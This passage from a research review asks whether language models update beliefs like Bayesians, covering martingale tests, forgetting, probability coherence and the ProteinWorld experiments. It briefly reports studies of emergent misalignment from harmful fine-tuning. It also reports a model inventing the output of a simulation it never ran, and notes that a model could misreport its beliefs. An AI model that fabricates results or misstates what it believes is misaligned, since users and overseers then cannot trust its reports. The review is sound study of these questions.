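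In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced misaligned features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. This is consistent with the character account, since a story about a villain provides little evidence about the Assistant.

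*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain with Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning models on human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment even when the answers were the most upvoted ones, although the most downvoted answers caused more. On the Bayesian account, good answers should be evidence of a helpful character. The models may instead have lost some of their earlier safety training, which would require no inference about who wrote the answers.

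How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the context in which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Behaviour spread less beyond its training context when that context's activations were further from those of the model's default character, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they first trained a context to resemble the default, behaviour then learned in that context spread more widely. This intervention is better evidence than the correlations alone. The result fits the Bayesian account, in which evidence about a shared character should affect every context that uses it, but they measured distances between activations, not posterior probabilities.

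Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that the simplest Bayesian account doesn't predict. They compared how often models misbehaved in the subject used for training and in other subjects. The two rates formed a nearly straight line after a probit transform, which converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. If fine-tuning only changed the weights of two fixed characters, both rates would be averages with the same weights, and the line would be straight without any transform. A population of characters with varying degrees of recklessness might produce the observed pattern, but over a narrow range of rates, a line that is straight without the transform is hard to tell apart from one that is straight after it.

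The choice of which layers to train is a more serious problem for the account. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice, the slope of the line for unsafe do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The training examples, and therefore the evidence about character, were the same in both cases. A full explanation would have to include where in the network the learning takes place.

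*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues, from role-playing questionnaires and from activations in Qwen3-235B, that harmful fine-tuning reduces a model's ability to represent different characters, as well as changing the prior weight it gives each one. If so, the likelihoods in the learning-curve formula would also change, and restoring the old prior would not undo that.

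## Tests of pretrained models' predictions for order effects, drift and forgetting

Many learning curves can look Bayesian if the prior is fitted freely, so some researchers test pretrained models against requirements that hold for any prior. A Bayesian who knows that the order of the examples carries no information makes the same forecast for every ordering. The forecast also stays the same on average when the Bayesian generates further examples from its own predictions. Released language models violate both requirements to some degree. Researchers disagree about how much these violations matter and whether some of them are correct inference about text in which order does carry information.

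### The martingale property

Suppose a model has read the observations z₁ to zₙ. Falck and colleagues say that its predictions have the martingale property if, for every value z and every number of steps k,

P(next observation is z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(observation k steps ahead is z | z₁, …, zₙ)

To estimate the right side, we let the model generate the observations in between, record its forecast for the next one, and average over many runs. The property therefore holds only if the model's forecast stays the same, on average, when it conditions on its own output.

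The earlier predictor with two sources meets this requirement. It first assigns probability 0.26 to a correct answer. That probability rises to 0.385 if it then generates a correct answer and falls to 0.216 if it generates a wrong one. The weighted average is 0.26 × 0.385 + 0.74 × 0.216, which is 0.26.

If a model samples from its own probabilities, then by the rules of probability its average forecast after one generated answer equals its original probability that the second answer is correct. If its predictions are also exchangeable, we can swap the first and second answers, so both have the same original probability of being correct. The average forecast therefore equals the original forecast for the first answer, which is the martingale property. A Bayesian who treats observations as independent given a latent variable has exchangeable predictions (de Finetti's theorem is the converse)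 and therefore has this property.

A violation would matter in the drug trial that Falck and colleagues describe. Halfway through, the company has results for 50 patients and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. The generated results contain no new information about the drug. If the forecast drifts as the model generates them, the predicted success rate for a patient depends on that patient's position in the sequence.

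Passing the test proves much less. A model that answers "yes" with 70% probability and then repeats its first answer forever has the martingale property, because its later forecasts are 100% in 70% of runs and 0% in the rest, which average to 70%. A forecaster that gradually forgets old flips can also pass, such as one that gives the latest flip 10% of the weight and its previous forecast 90%. If its previous forecast was p and it generates the next flip itself, its new forecast will average 0.9p + 0.1p, or p. Its predictions still depend on the order of the flips, so a test for drift can miss an order effect.

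### Coins, numbers and symptoms

Falck and colleagues ran the original tests on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a set of observations, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether the average value changed as the continuations went on. They also checked whether one generated value predicted the changes that followed it. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model and recorded the range that contained 95% of its results.

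With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models stayed largely within this range while generating 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4 on coins that landed heads 30% and 50% of the time. When the models generated 100 flips, they deviated more often.

The violations were clearer on the other data. One prompt contained 100 numbers from a bell curve with a mean of −1, and every model except GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian range while generating the next 50. Another prompt described 80 patients in words. Those with a symptom had the disease 70% of the time, and those without the symptom had it 30%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed that test.

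Drift over long sequences is weaker evidence than the failures on short sequences of numbers and patients. If a model has a 1% chance at each flip of switching to some other behaviour, it does so in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and 63% of sequences of 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, and so rely mainly on short sequences and remove outliers.

They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank, using the spread in the share of heads across generated sequences. For a Bayesian, this spread halves when the number of observed flips quadruples. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate. Forgetting old flips would slow the shrinking, but this experiment doesn't show whether that was the cause.

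Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. For these models, they have good evidence against one version of the hypothesis, in which the model treats the observations as exchangeable. An unusual prior over the coin's bias wouldn't explain the failed tests, because after 50 flips almost any reasonable prior gives nearly the same test results. But a Bayesian who thinks the coin's bias might change could fail these tests.

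### Drift in newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of random numbers. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, with all earlier answers left in the prompt. Llama's average forecast shifted during roughly the first five answers, then settled. This is the opposite of the coin experiments, where the problem grew with length.

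Putting a few seed answers in the prompt reduced the early drift. The model had produced these answers independently when asked the question in the normal way. Fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts match its later ones also reduced the drift, and using both methods worked best.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief from the start but can't express it immediately. Their accuracy figures add to the worry that the model may instead be repeating its earlier answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when they took its answer from a long run without seed answers. Five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Without them, the forecast had apparently settled on something worse than the model's first answer, and a model that increasingly copies its earlier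 answers would settle regardless of what it believed. Kim and colleagues also find that reducing drift does not always improve calibration.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to written reasoning in models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 in *Martingale Score*. Another model scored how strongly each text favoured a claim at the beginning and at the end. If the reasoning were Bayesian, the starting score would not predict the direction of the change. Instead, models that initially favoured a claim tended to favour it more strongly by the end. Random errors in the starting scores would bias the result in the opposite direction, but the same pattern could appear if the scoring model rated longer arguments as more confident.

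### Discounting old evidence

Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and then tails ten times. A uniform prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail, so the forecast for heads is 11/22, or 0.50. Now suppose each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a discount factor, γ, of 0.9. The ten tails then have a total weight of 6.5 and the ten older heads a total weight of 2.3. The forecast for heads falls to (1 + 2.3) / (2 + 8.8), or about 0.30.

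Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, fitted such a factor, γ, to several open models. They gave each model 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. In their version the prior fades as well, which would lower the forecast in the example to 0.27. In the long run, the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ in the forecast.

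| Model | γ, base | Weight of latest flip | γ, instruction-tuned | Weight of latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% | 0.31 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.47 | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% | 0.91 | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models generally discount older flips more, but Mistral does the opposite, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. They also conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors rather than faulty updating. The models started with a bias towards heads, and a few example flips improved their forecasts a lot. But a forecaster that gives more than half the weight to the latest flip has almost no memory, which is faulty updating if the coin's bias is fixed.

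In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) extended the method to a loaded die and to numbers drawn from a bell curve. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the same three models and found a discount factor γ below 1 in every case, with stronger discounting after instruction tuning. The discounted formula fitted well, and its divergence from the models' forecasts was typically under 13% of the total error the researchers calculated. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) fits a similar factor and likens the models' forgetting to human memory.

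The two teams' evidence on the mechanism conflicts. Gupta and colleagues found that how much attention a model gave to a group of flips was unrelated to the quality of its forecast. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and departures from the discounted formula, but only for Llama on the die task. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe attention and the quality of inference as decoupled.

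A more basic problem is that in both studies the source changes halfway through, so a good forecaster ought to discount the older observations. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a 1% probability that the coin was swapped once, at an unknown point, and a uniform prior over each coin's bias. After seeing ten heads and then ten tails, which a single coin is very unlikely to produce, this Bayesian is about 95% sure of a swap and gives heads a probability of 0.11 on the next flip. This forecast follows from Bayes' rule, and it discounts the older flips more sharply than γ = 0.9 does.

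*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins whose bias stayed fixed for all 100 flips. The forecasts moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. A different prior can't easily explain the larger models' overconfidence. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a uniform prior gives a forecast of 74.5%, and so does a prior equivalent to having already seen seven heads in ten flips. Simple forgetting doesn't explain the overconfidence either, since it would make the forecasts vary more but leave their average near 75%.

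The smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips one per message instead of all in one prompt. The format is not evidence about the coin, so this difference is more likely to be an error than a sensible response to order.

Nearly all these tests require the model's token probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues note are unavailable for closed models such as Claude. The results therefore come mostly from open models that are much less capable than the best current systems.

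### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and ask what it costs. They compare a model's forecasts for many orderings of the same examples with a single Bayesian forecast, and prove that

average KL(Bayes ‖ one ordering) = KL(Bayes ‖ average of orderings) + ordering cost

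The ordering term is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is the same for every ordering. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.7 for one ordering of the flips and 0.3 for the other. Its average forecast is 0.5, so the first term on the right is zero. Each forecast still diverges from the correct probability by 0.126 bits, all of it due to the ordering.

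Chlon and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5 models on sequences of symbols. With 256 examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model was within 0.020 bits of the Bayesian forecast for two symbols and 0.039 bits for four. The 14-billion-parameter model was even closer. The researchers calculated these figures after mixing in 1% of a uniform forecast, which prevents very large penalties.

Such long prompts can't show that the forecasts are Bayesian, because counting how often each symbol has appeared gives almost the same answer. Short prompts make the two easier to distinguish. With four examples and four possible symbols, the smaller model's average forecast was 0.12 bits from the Bayesian one and 0.88 bits from the raw frequencies. But raw frequencies are a weak comparison, since in 98% of these prompts they gave some possible symbol a probability of zero. Adding one to every count before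 dividing, which is itself a Bayesian rule with a uniform prior, fitted about as well as the Bayesian forecast.

In further experiments, Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each token. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of 21, and the average loss rose only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where the first example was the relevant one, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Small transformers trained without positional encoding had no order effects beyond rounding error.

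The effect of order on loss varies widely between tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples reduced the loss only negligibly, from 0.7235 to 0.7212. On factual questions with several pieces of evidence in the prompt, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that, for classification and regression, the standard deviation of the loss across example orderings was about 11% of its mean. The paper describes this variation as minor but predicts that order will matter more for mathematical reasoning.

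"Bayesian in expectation" is therefore a fair description of some results, but it refers to an average over orderings, which users rarely see. Someone who runs a prompt once gets the forecast for one ordering, and in the example above every such forecast is wrong. Averaging the forecasts from several orderings is a practical remedy when order carries no information and the extra computation is acceptable.

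### Whether attention to order is a mistake

One reply to all these tests is that real text is not exchangeable. In a news archive or a conversation, later statements often correct earlier ones, so a model trained on such text should give recent evidence more weight. A prompt that lists coin flips may not make clear that one unchanging coin produced them all. Some discounting of earlier flips would then be correct under the pretraining prior.

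Training experiments support part of this reply. Zhu and colleagues trained their small transformer on data whose order carried no information. Shuffling the datasets in its prompt barely changed its forecasts (a divergence of about 0.0002), although its design did not force it to ignore order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, shuffling earlier trials hardly changed the models' forecasts. Shuffling did change the forecasts in another task, where order mattered because each offer of money depended on the previous answer.

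But taken too far, the reply makes the Bayesian claim empty, for the same reason that giving every document its own source does. Testing the claim requires stating in advance which features of the prompt should make no difference.

The reply also doesn't help a user who knows that order is irrelevant. In the drug trial, the company shouldn't use the model's forecast without correcting it, whether the forecast drifts because of a reasonable expectation about web text or a flaw in the model's calculations.

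Another defence is that any approximation will fail a strict enough test. *Position* (2026), which argues that the systems coordinating AI agents should follow Bayes' rule, points out that even networks designed to be Bayesian can break the rule because their inference is approximate. Falck and colleagues allow for approximation by calculating how large a violation is acceptable. The defence works for the tiny losses on MMLU but is much less convincing for forecasts that move towards certainty when the evidence supports 75%.

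### Telling a different prior from a failure to update

A useful experiment would vary what the prompt says about the source of the flips. If it states that a single coin produced them all, the Bayesian who suspected a swap should return to a forecast of 0.50 after ten heads and ten tails. A model that keeps discounting the earlier flips has either failed to update correctly or failed to use the statement. The second failure is worth checking for because, when Gupta and colleagues told base models how often a coin landed heads, the models mostly still gave heads a probability of 60–80%, whatever the stated figure.

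Long, stable sequences would also help. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior and an unchanging coin, whether the hundredth flip lands heads or tails changes the forecast by about one percentage point. With γ = 0.9, it changes the forecast by about ten points, and so does the thousandth flip. If a Bayesian allows for one swap, each new flip should still barely change the forecast after a long run with no sign of a swap. If a model's forecasts still jump with every flip, a belief in occasional swaps can't explain it.

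Researchers can also test for weaker symmetries. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes Markov exchangeability, which applies when each observation may depend on the one before it. Two sequences must then have the same probability if they start with the same value and contain the same number of each transition. With H for heads and T for tails, HHTH and HTHH both start with H and contain one HH, one HT and one TH. A Bayesian who expects streaks may give HHHT a different probability, but must give HHTH and HTHH the same one. A model that gives those two different probabilities is using order in a way that an expectation of streaks cannot justify.

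The most direct approach is to recover the prior and the posterior separately. Aswadi and colleagues estimate both from the share of heads in long sequences the model generates. As with the earlier two-source predictor, sequences from an empty prompt reflect the prior, and sequences that follow real flips reflect the posterior. The model updates correctly if and only if Bayes' rule turns the first into the second, however unusual its prior.

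A single forecast isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because different beliefs may produce the same number. Someone certain that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. After one flip, the first person's forecast stays at 0.5, while the second person's moves to 0 or 1. Aswadi and colleagues tested their method on a small transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, both the recovered prior and the recovered posterior closely matched the exact ones.

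The method is harder to apply to released models because it requires long generated sequences that are exchangeable, or at least Markov exchangeable. If a model drifts as it generates, the share of heads at the end reflects the drift as well as the model's initial belief.

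## Tests of the probabilities that models state

Researchers can ask a language model for probabilities, then check whether they are consistent with each other and whether they change correctly when the model is given new evidence. In 2024, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reported that models' answers often broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's. Some recent models can calculate a posterior almost exactly if they work it out in writing, but they still give inconsistent answers to related questions asked in separate conversations.

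### Dutch books

In the earlier example of a Dutch book, the agent lost money because its probabilities for two outcomes, 0.6 and 0.5, added up to more than 1. If they were 0.4 and 0.5, a bookmaker would instead buy both contracts from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1. In general, if the agent assigns probability qⱼ to event j and holds sⱼ contracts on it (a negative number if it has sold them), its total gain is

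Σ sⱼ ( 1ⱼ − qⱼ )

where 1ⱼ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative whatever happens. One exists exactly when the probabilities violate the axioms, so researchers can test coherence without waiting to see which events occur.

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in answers to forecasting questions about politics, business and other news. They checked whether an event and its negation had probabilities that added up to 1, whether a narrower event ever had a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and whether two wordings of the same question got the same answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, gave these answers in separate conversations:

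| One question | Answer | A related question | Answer | Guaranteed loss per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% | 0.23 |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it control at least 75%? | 80% | 0.20 or more |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will its death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.07 |

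In the Donbas example, the model would buy the 75% contract for 0.80 and sell the 70% contract for 0.60. If Russia controlled at least 75%, the two payouts would cancel. If it controlled between 70% and 75%, the model would pay another 1.

When the researchers asked the related questions in separate conversations, violations occurred in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. It also fell markedly for the older Qwen-2.5-32B.

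The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because in a single conversation the model can see its earlier answers. Having written 35%, it only has to subtract from 100%. The result for separate conversations probably makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers sampled the answers with some randomness, so an identical question could get two different numbers, and they counted any mismatch, however small, as a violation. One pair of wordings also asked whether courts would "block" a rule and whether they would "strike down" the rule, but a court can block a rule without striking it down.

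In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how far a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from summing to 1, and compared the gap with random variation. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked whether a label was right and whether it was not right. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stated probabilities whose sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model's first token was "yes", the average gap was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The same model can therefore look more or less coherent depending on how researchers obtain the probability. For Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, the gap was 0.064, about five times what its variation between repeated calls would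 explain.

### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

A model can state coherent probabilities and still change them by the wrong amount when it gets new evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested this in two settings. In their version of Twenty Questions, the model keeps a list of candidate animals and narrows it down with yes-or-no questions. Nobody can write down the correct posterior over all animals, so the researchers build one from the model's own judgments. They ask the model how probable each answer would be for each candidate, multiply each candidate's likelihoods and normalise the results.

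Suppose the model thinks an otter would produce the two observed answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a fox with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. Starting from equal priors, it should favour the otter by three to one. The researchers separately ask the model how well each animal fits all the answers so far, and compare the result with that ratio. This comparison measures only consistency, so a model with false beliefs about otters could still pass.

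ProteinWorld, the other setting, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. Each world contains eight fictional protein classes with eight measurable attributes, and the model must identify a hidden protein using up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and every probability distribution needed to apply Bayes' rule. The names and numbers are new in each world, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

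In one example with four proteins, the model measures an attribute and gets −1.466. The attribute has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 in Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 in Nebulase. The normal distribution gives densities of 0.354 and 0.012, and the other two proteins are practically impossible. With equal priors, the posterior probability of Xylocorein is 0.354/0.366, or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643, which favors the right protein but corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 29. With reasoning, it answered 0.967.

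The full experiments followed this pattern. Filbry and colleagues ran five open models without reasoning, and none updated accurately in either setting. By the end, the models gave the right answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did when it chose its own experiments. Part of this gap may be because the models chose less informative experiments. Three of the models could also reason at length before answering. When they did, their posteriors in ProteinWorld were close to exact after any number of experiments, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In Twenty Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

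These posteriors had closed-form solutions, so a model can calculate them with a formula. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another nonlinearly and the experiments are noisy, so the likelihoods are integrals with no closed form. The usual way to estimate them is Monte Carlo simulation, which averages results over many random samples. The table compares Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers in one case with the researchers' own simulation.

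| Protein | Researchers' simulation | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, the model set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then made up the output of one it hadn't run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and wrongly ruled out two proteins, which no later evidence could restore. Once it could run Python, the model wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Gemma-4-31B didn't invent a simulation when it couldn't run code, so not all reasoning models do this.

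None of these models was among the strongest available in October 2026. Filbry and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 to help edit the paper and tidy its code. The best models may therefore not show the same failures when they answer without reasoning. The successes are more likely to carry over, since a stronger model should be able to do the same calculations.

BED-LLM, a system for playing Twenty Questions, gets only individual likelihoods from the model and does all the updating in ordinary software. Filbry and colleagues found that three newer reasoning models did about as well when they ran the whole process themselves.

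### Calculating a posterior and predicting as if from one

A model uses Bayes' rule explicitly when it writes out a likelihood for each hypothesis, multiplies by the prior and normalises. Each line it writes becomes input for the next. The theory of in-context learning concerns implicit inference, in which the network's prediction of the next token matches a posterior predictive distribution although the text doesn't mention probability. The network then has to compute this prediction from the evidence in a fixed number of steps.

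Either ability can exist without the other. The small transformers that reproduced exact posteriors on artificial tasks could not have explained Bayes' rule, and a model that solves ProteinWorld perfectly may still change its forecast for a coin when someone reorders the past flips. Explicit calculation works only when the model recognises that a problem calls for it and has usable likelihoods. ProteinWorld supplies these likelihoods, but a doctor or scientist would rarely have them.

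The experiments with reasoning and code measure explicit calculation, while the martingale tests and the Twenty Questions experiments without reasoning, in which Filbry and colleagues used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", measure implicit inference. A number that a model states immediately is harder to classify. The network produces it without written steps, but it is still a claim about a probability and may differ from the probabilities the model uses to predict text, as the two sets of results for Qwen3.8-27B show.

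Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested implicit updating in base models. One of their texts is about literature. They measure the probability that the sentence "My favourite author is" continues with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare", with and without an earlier remark about enjoying social observers. They also measure the probability of the remark after each author's name. For each pair of authors, they compare

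expected change = log( P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare) )

observed change = log posterior odds − log prior odds

Under Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 such comparisons.

The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for both Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because measures of error penalise models that make more confident predictions.

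Correlation is a lenient test, because a model that always changed its log odds by a tenth of the right amount would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. Every model tested changed its log odds too little. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.46, so a remark four times as probable from one author as from the other would typically change the odds by a factor of only 1.9. Errors in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

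The test also compares different texts. People who name an author and then describe their taste may choose different words from people who describe their taste first. A perfect predictor of text would reflect that difference, so it could have a coefficient below 1 without error.

### When exact updating makes forecasts worse

Bayes' rule gives inaccurate posteriors if the likelihoods are inaccurate. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a symptom is twice as common among them as among other patients. The correct probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease is 0.18. If a model's likelihoods make the symptom ten times as common, its posterior should be 0.53 to be consistent with them. A posterior of 0.20 would be inconsistent with those likelihoods but much closer to the correct value.

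*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) defines an information processing gap, which measures how far a model's update is from the one Bayes' rule prescribes. According to Filbry and colleagues, the comparison uses priors and likelihoods that the model itself supplies for four fixed hypotheses. Some ways of asking a model to use evidence gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to draw on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so following it exactly worsens performance.

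A large gap therefore isn't always a reason to force a model to follow Bayes' rule, because the remedy depends on where the error lies. If a user has reliable likelihoods, such as measured error rates for a medical test, it is better to supply them and have the model calculate. The model's direct answer may be more accurate when its own guesses are the only likelihoods available, and the user can check this on cases with known outcomes.

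### Training models to update

Developers can also train models to update well without writing out their working. Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Communications*, fine-tuned language models to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues used these models in the flight experiment described earlier, where the copy trained to imitate the assistant did better than the copy trained on users' true choices. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with the assistant about as often as it would have by guessing.

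The two fine-tuned copies also made different mistakes. When the copy trained on the assistant was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. The copy trained on true choices gave them 48% and 26%. The first copy's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's uncertainty (0.61) than the second copy's did (0.30).

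The likely reason for this difference is that true choices are a noisy signal. If the evidence gives a 60% chance that a user will pick flight 1, the user picks another flight in about four in ten similar training cases, whereas the assistant recommends flight 1 every time. A model can therefore learn more from the assistant when data is limited. With enough training, the copy trained on true choices should usually have recommended the same flights as the assistant, because the posterior predictive distribution is the optimum for log loss on those choices. A perfect imitator of the assistant would put all its probability on flight 1, so training on the assistant's recommendations is better suited to choosing flights than to forecasting users' choices.

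### Whether stated beliefs match decisions

A stated probability is more useful if it explains what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated probabilities explain models' decisions on four medical tasks. They gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

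If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient has a condition, the model's diagnosis should add none. Suppose the model states a 30% probability of the condition for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If half of the 40 have the condition but only 17% of the 60 do, the diagnoses must reflect information that the stated 30% left out.

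Yamin and colleagues found that the decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task, though usually only a little. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Rounding could account for some of this. If a model writes 30% for everything from 27% to 33%, its decisions can contain slightly more information than its stated probabilities.

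The researchers also checked whether a higher stated probability made the model more likely to choose actions that suit a sick patient. It clearly did in nine combinations, while six were inconclusive and one, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever, failed. The researchers prove that a nearly rational decision-maker who held the stated beliefs could behave as the model does if and only if both conditions are met. A model could still meet both by misreporting its beliefs and acting consistently with the false report.

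Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another. For example, if a doctor doesn't know whether a patient smokes, the probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group. The language models' answers usually departed from this rule much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the data. Models whose stated probabilities matched their decisions well were not necessarily more coherent.

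### Whether a language model could ever be coherent

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that incoherence is built into the way language models produce answers. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model divides its token probabilities among three views of how probable A and B are, each coherent by itself.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
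| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it follows view 1 for A and for B. But for "A or B", views 2 and 3 both give 30%, and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds that of view 1. The model therefore answers 30%, 40% and 30%, although the last should be the sum of the other two. If each bet pays $100, a bookmaker can sell the model bets on A and B for $30 and $40, buy a bet on "A or B" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happens.

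Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. A trader could take the model through this cycle repeatedly and charge a small fee for every swap, which economists call a money pump.

The argument assumes that a model's token probabilities reflect the meaning of the questions and that they are spread over several answers. Goldstein defends the second assumption by saying that text about probabilities varies as much as other text, and that training discourages extreme predictions.

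That defence is weak. Language models often assign nearly all the probability to one next token when the earlier text determines it. After Gemma-4-31B has written out the densities for each protein, the only sensible continuation is 0.967. Developers can also reward a model for accurate forecasts instead of typical text. If they score its stated probabilities by log loss, the best answer to the question about A is the weighted average, 21%. A model that always stated the average would be coherent. Even without new training, a user could ask each question many times and average the sampled answers. Under Goldstein's assumptions, the averages would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly. The incoherence therefore comes from using a single answer to each question, and next-word prediction does not make it unavoidable.

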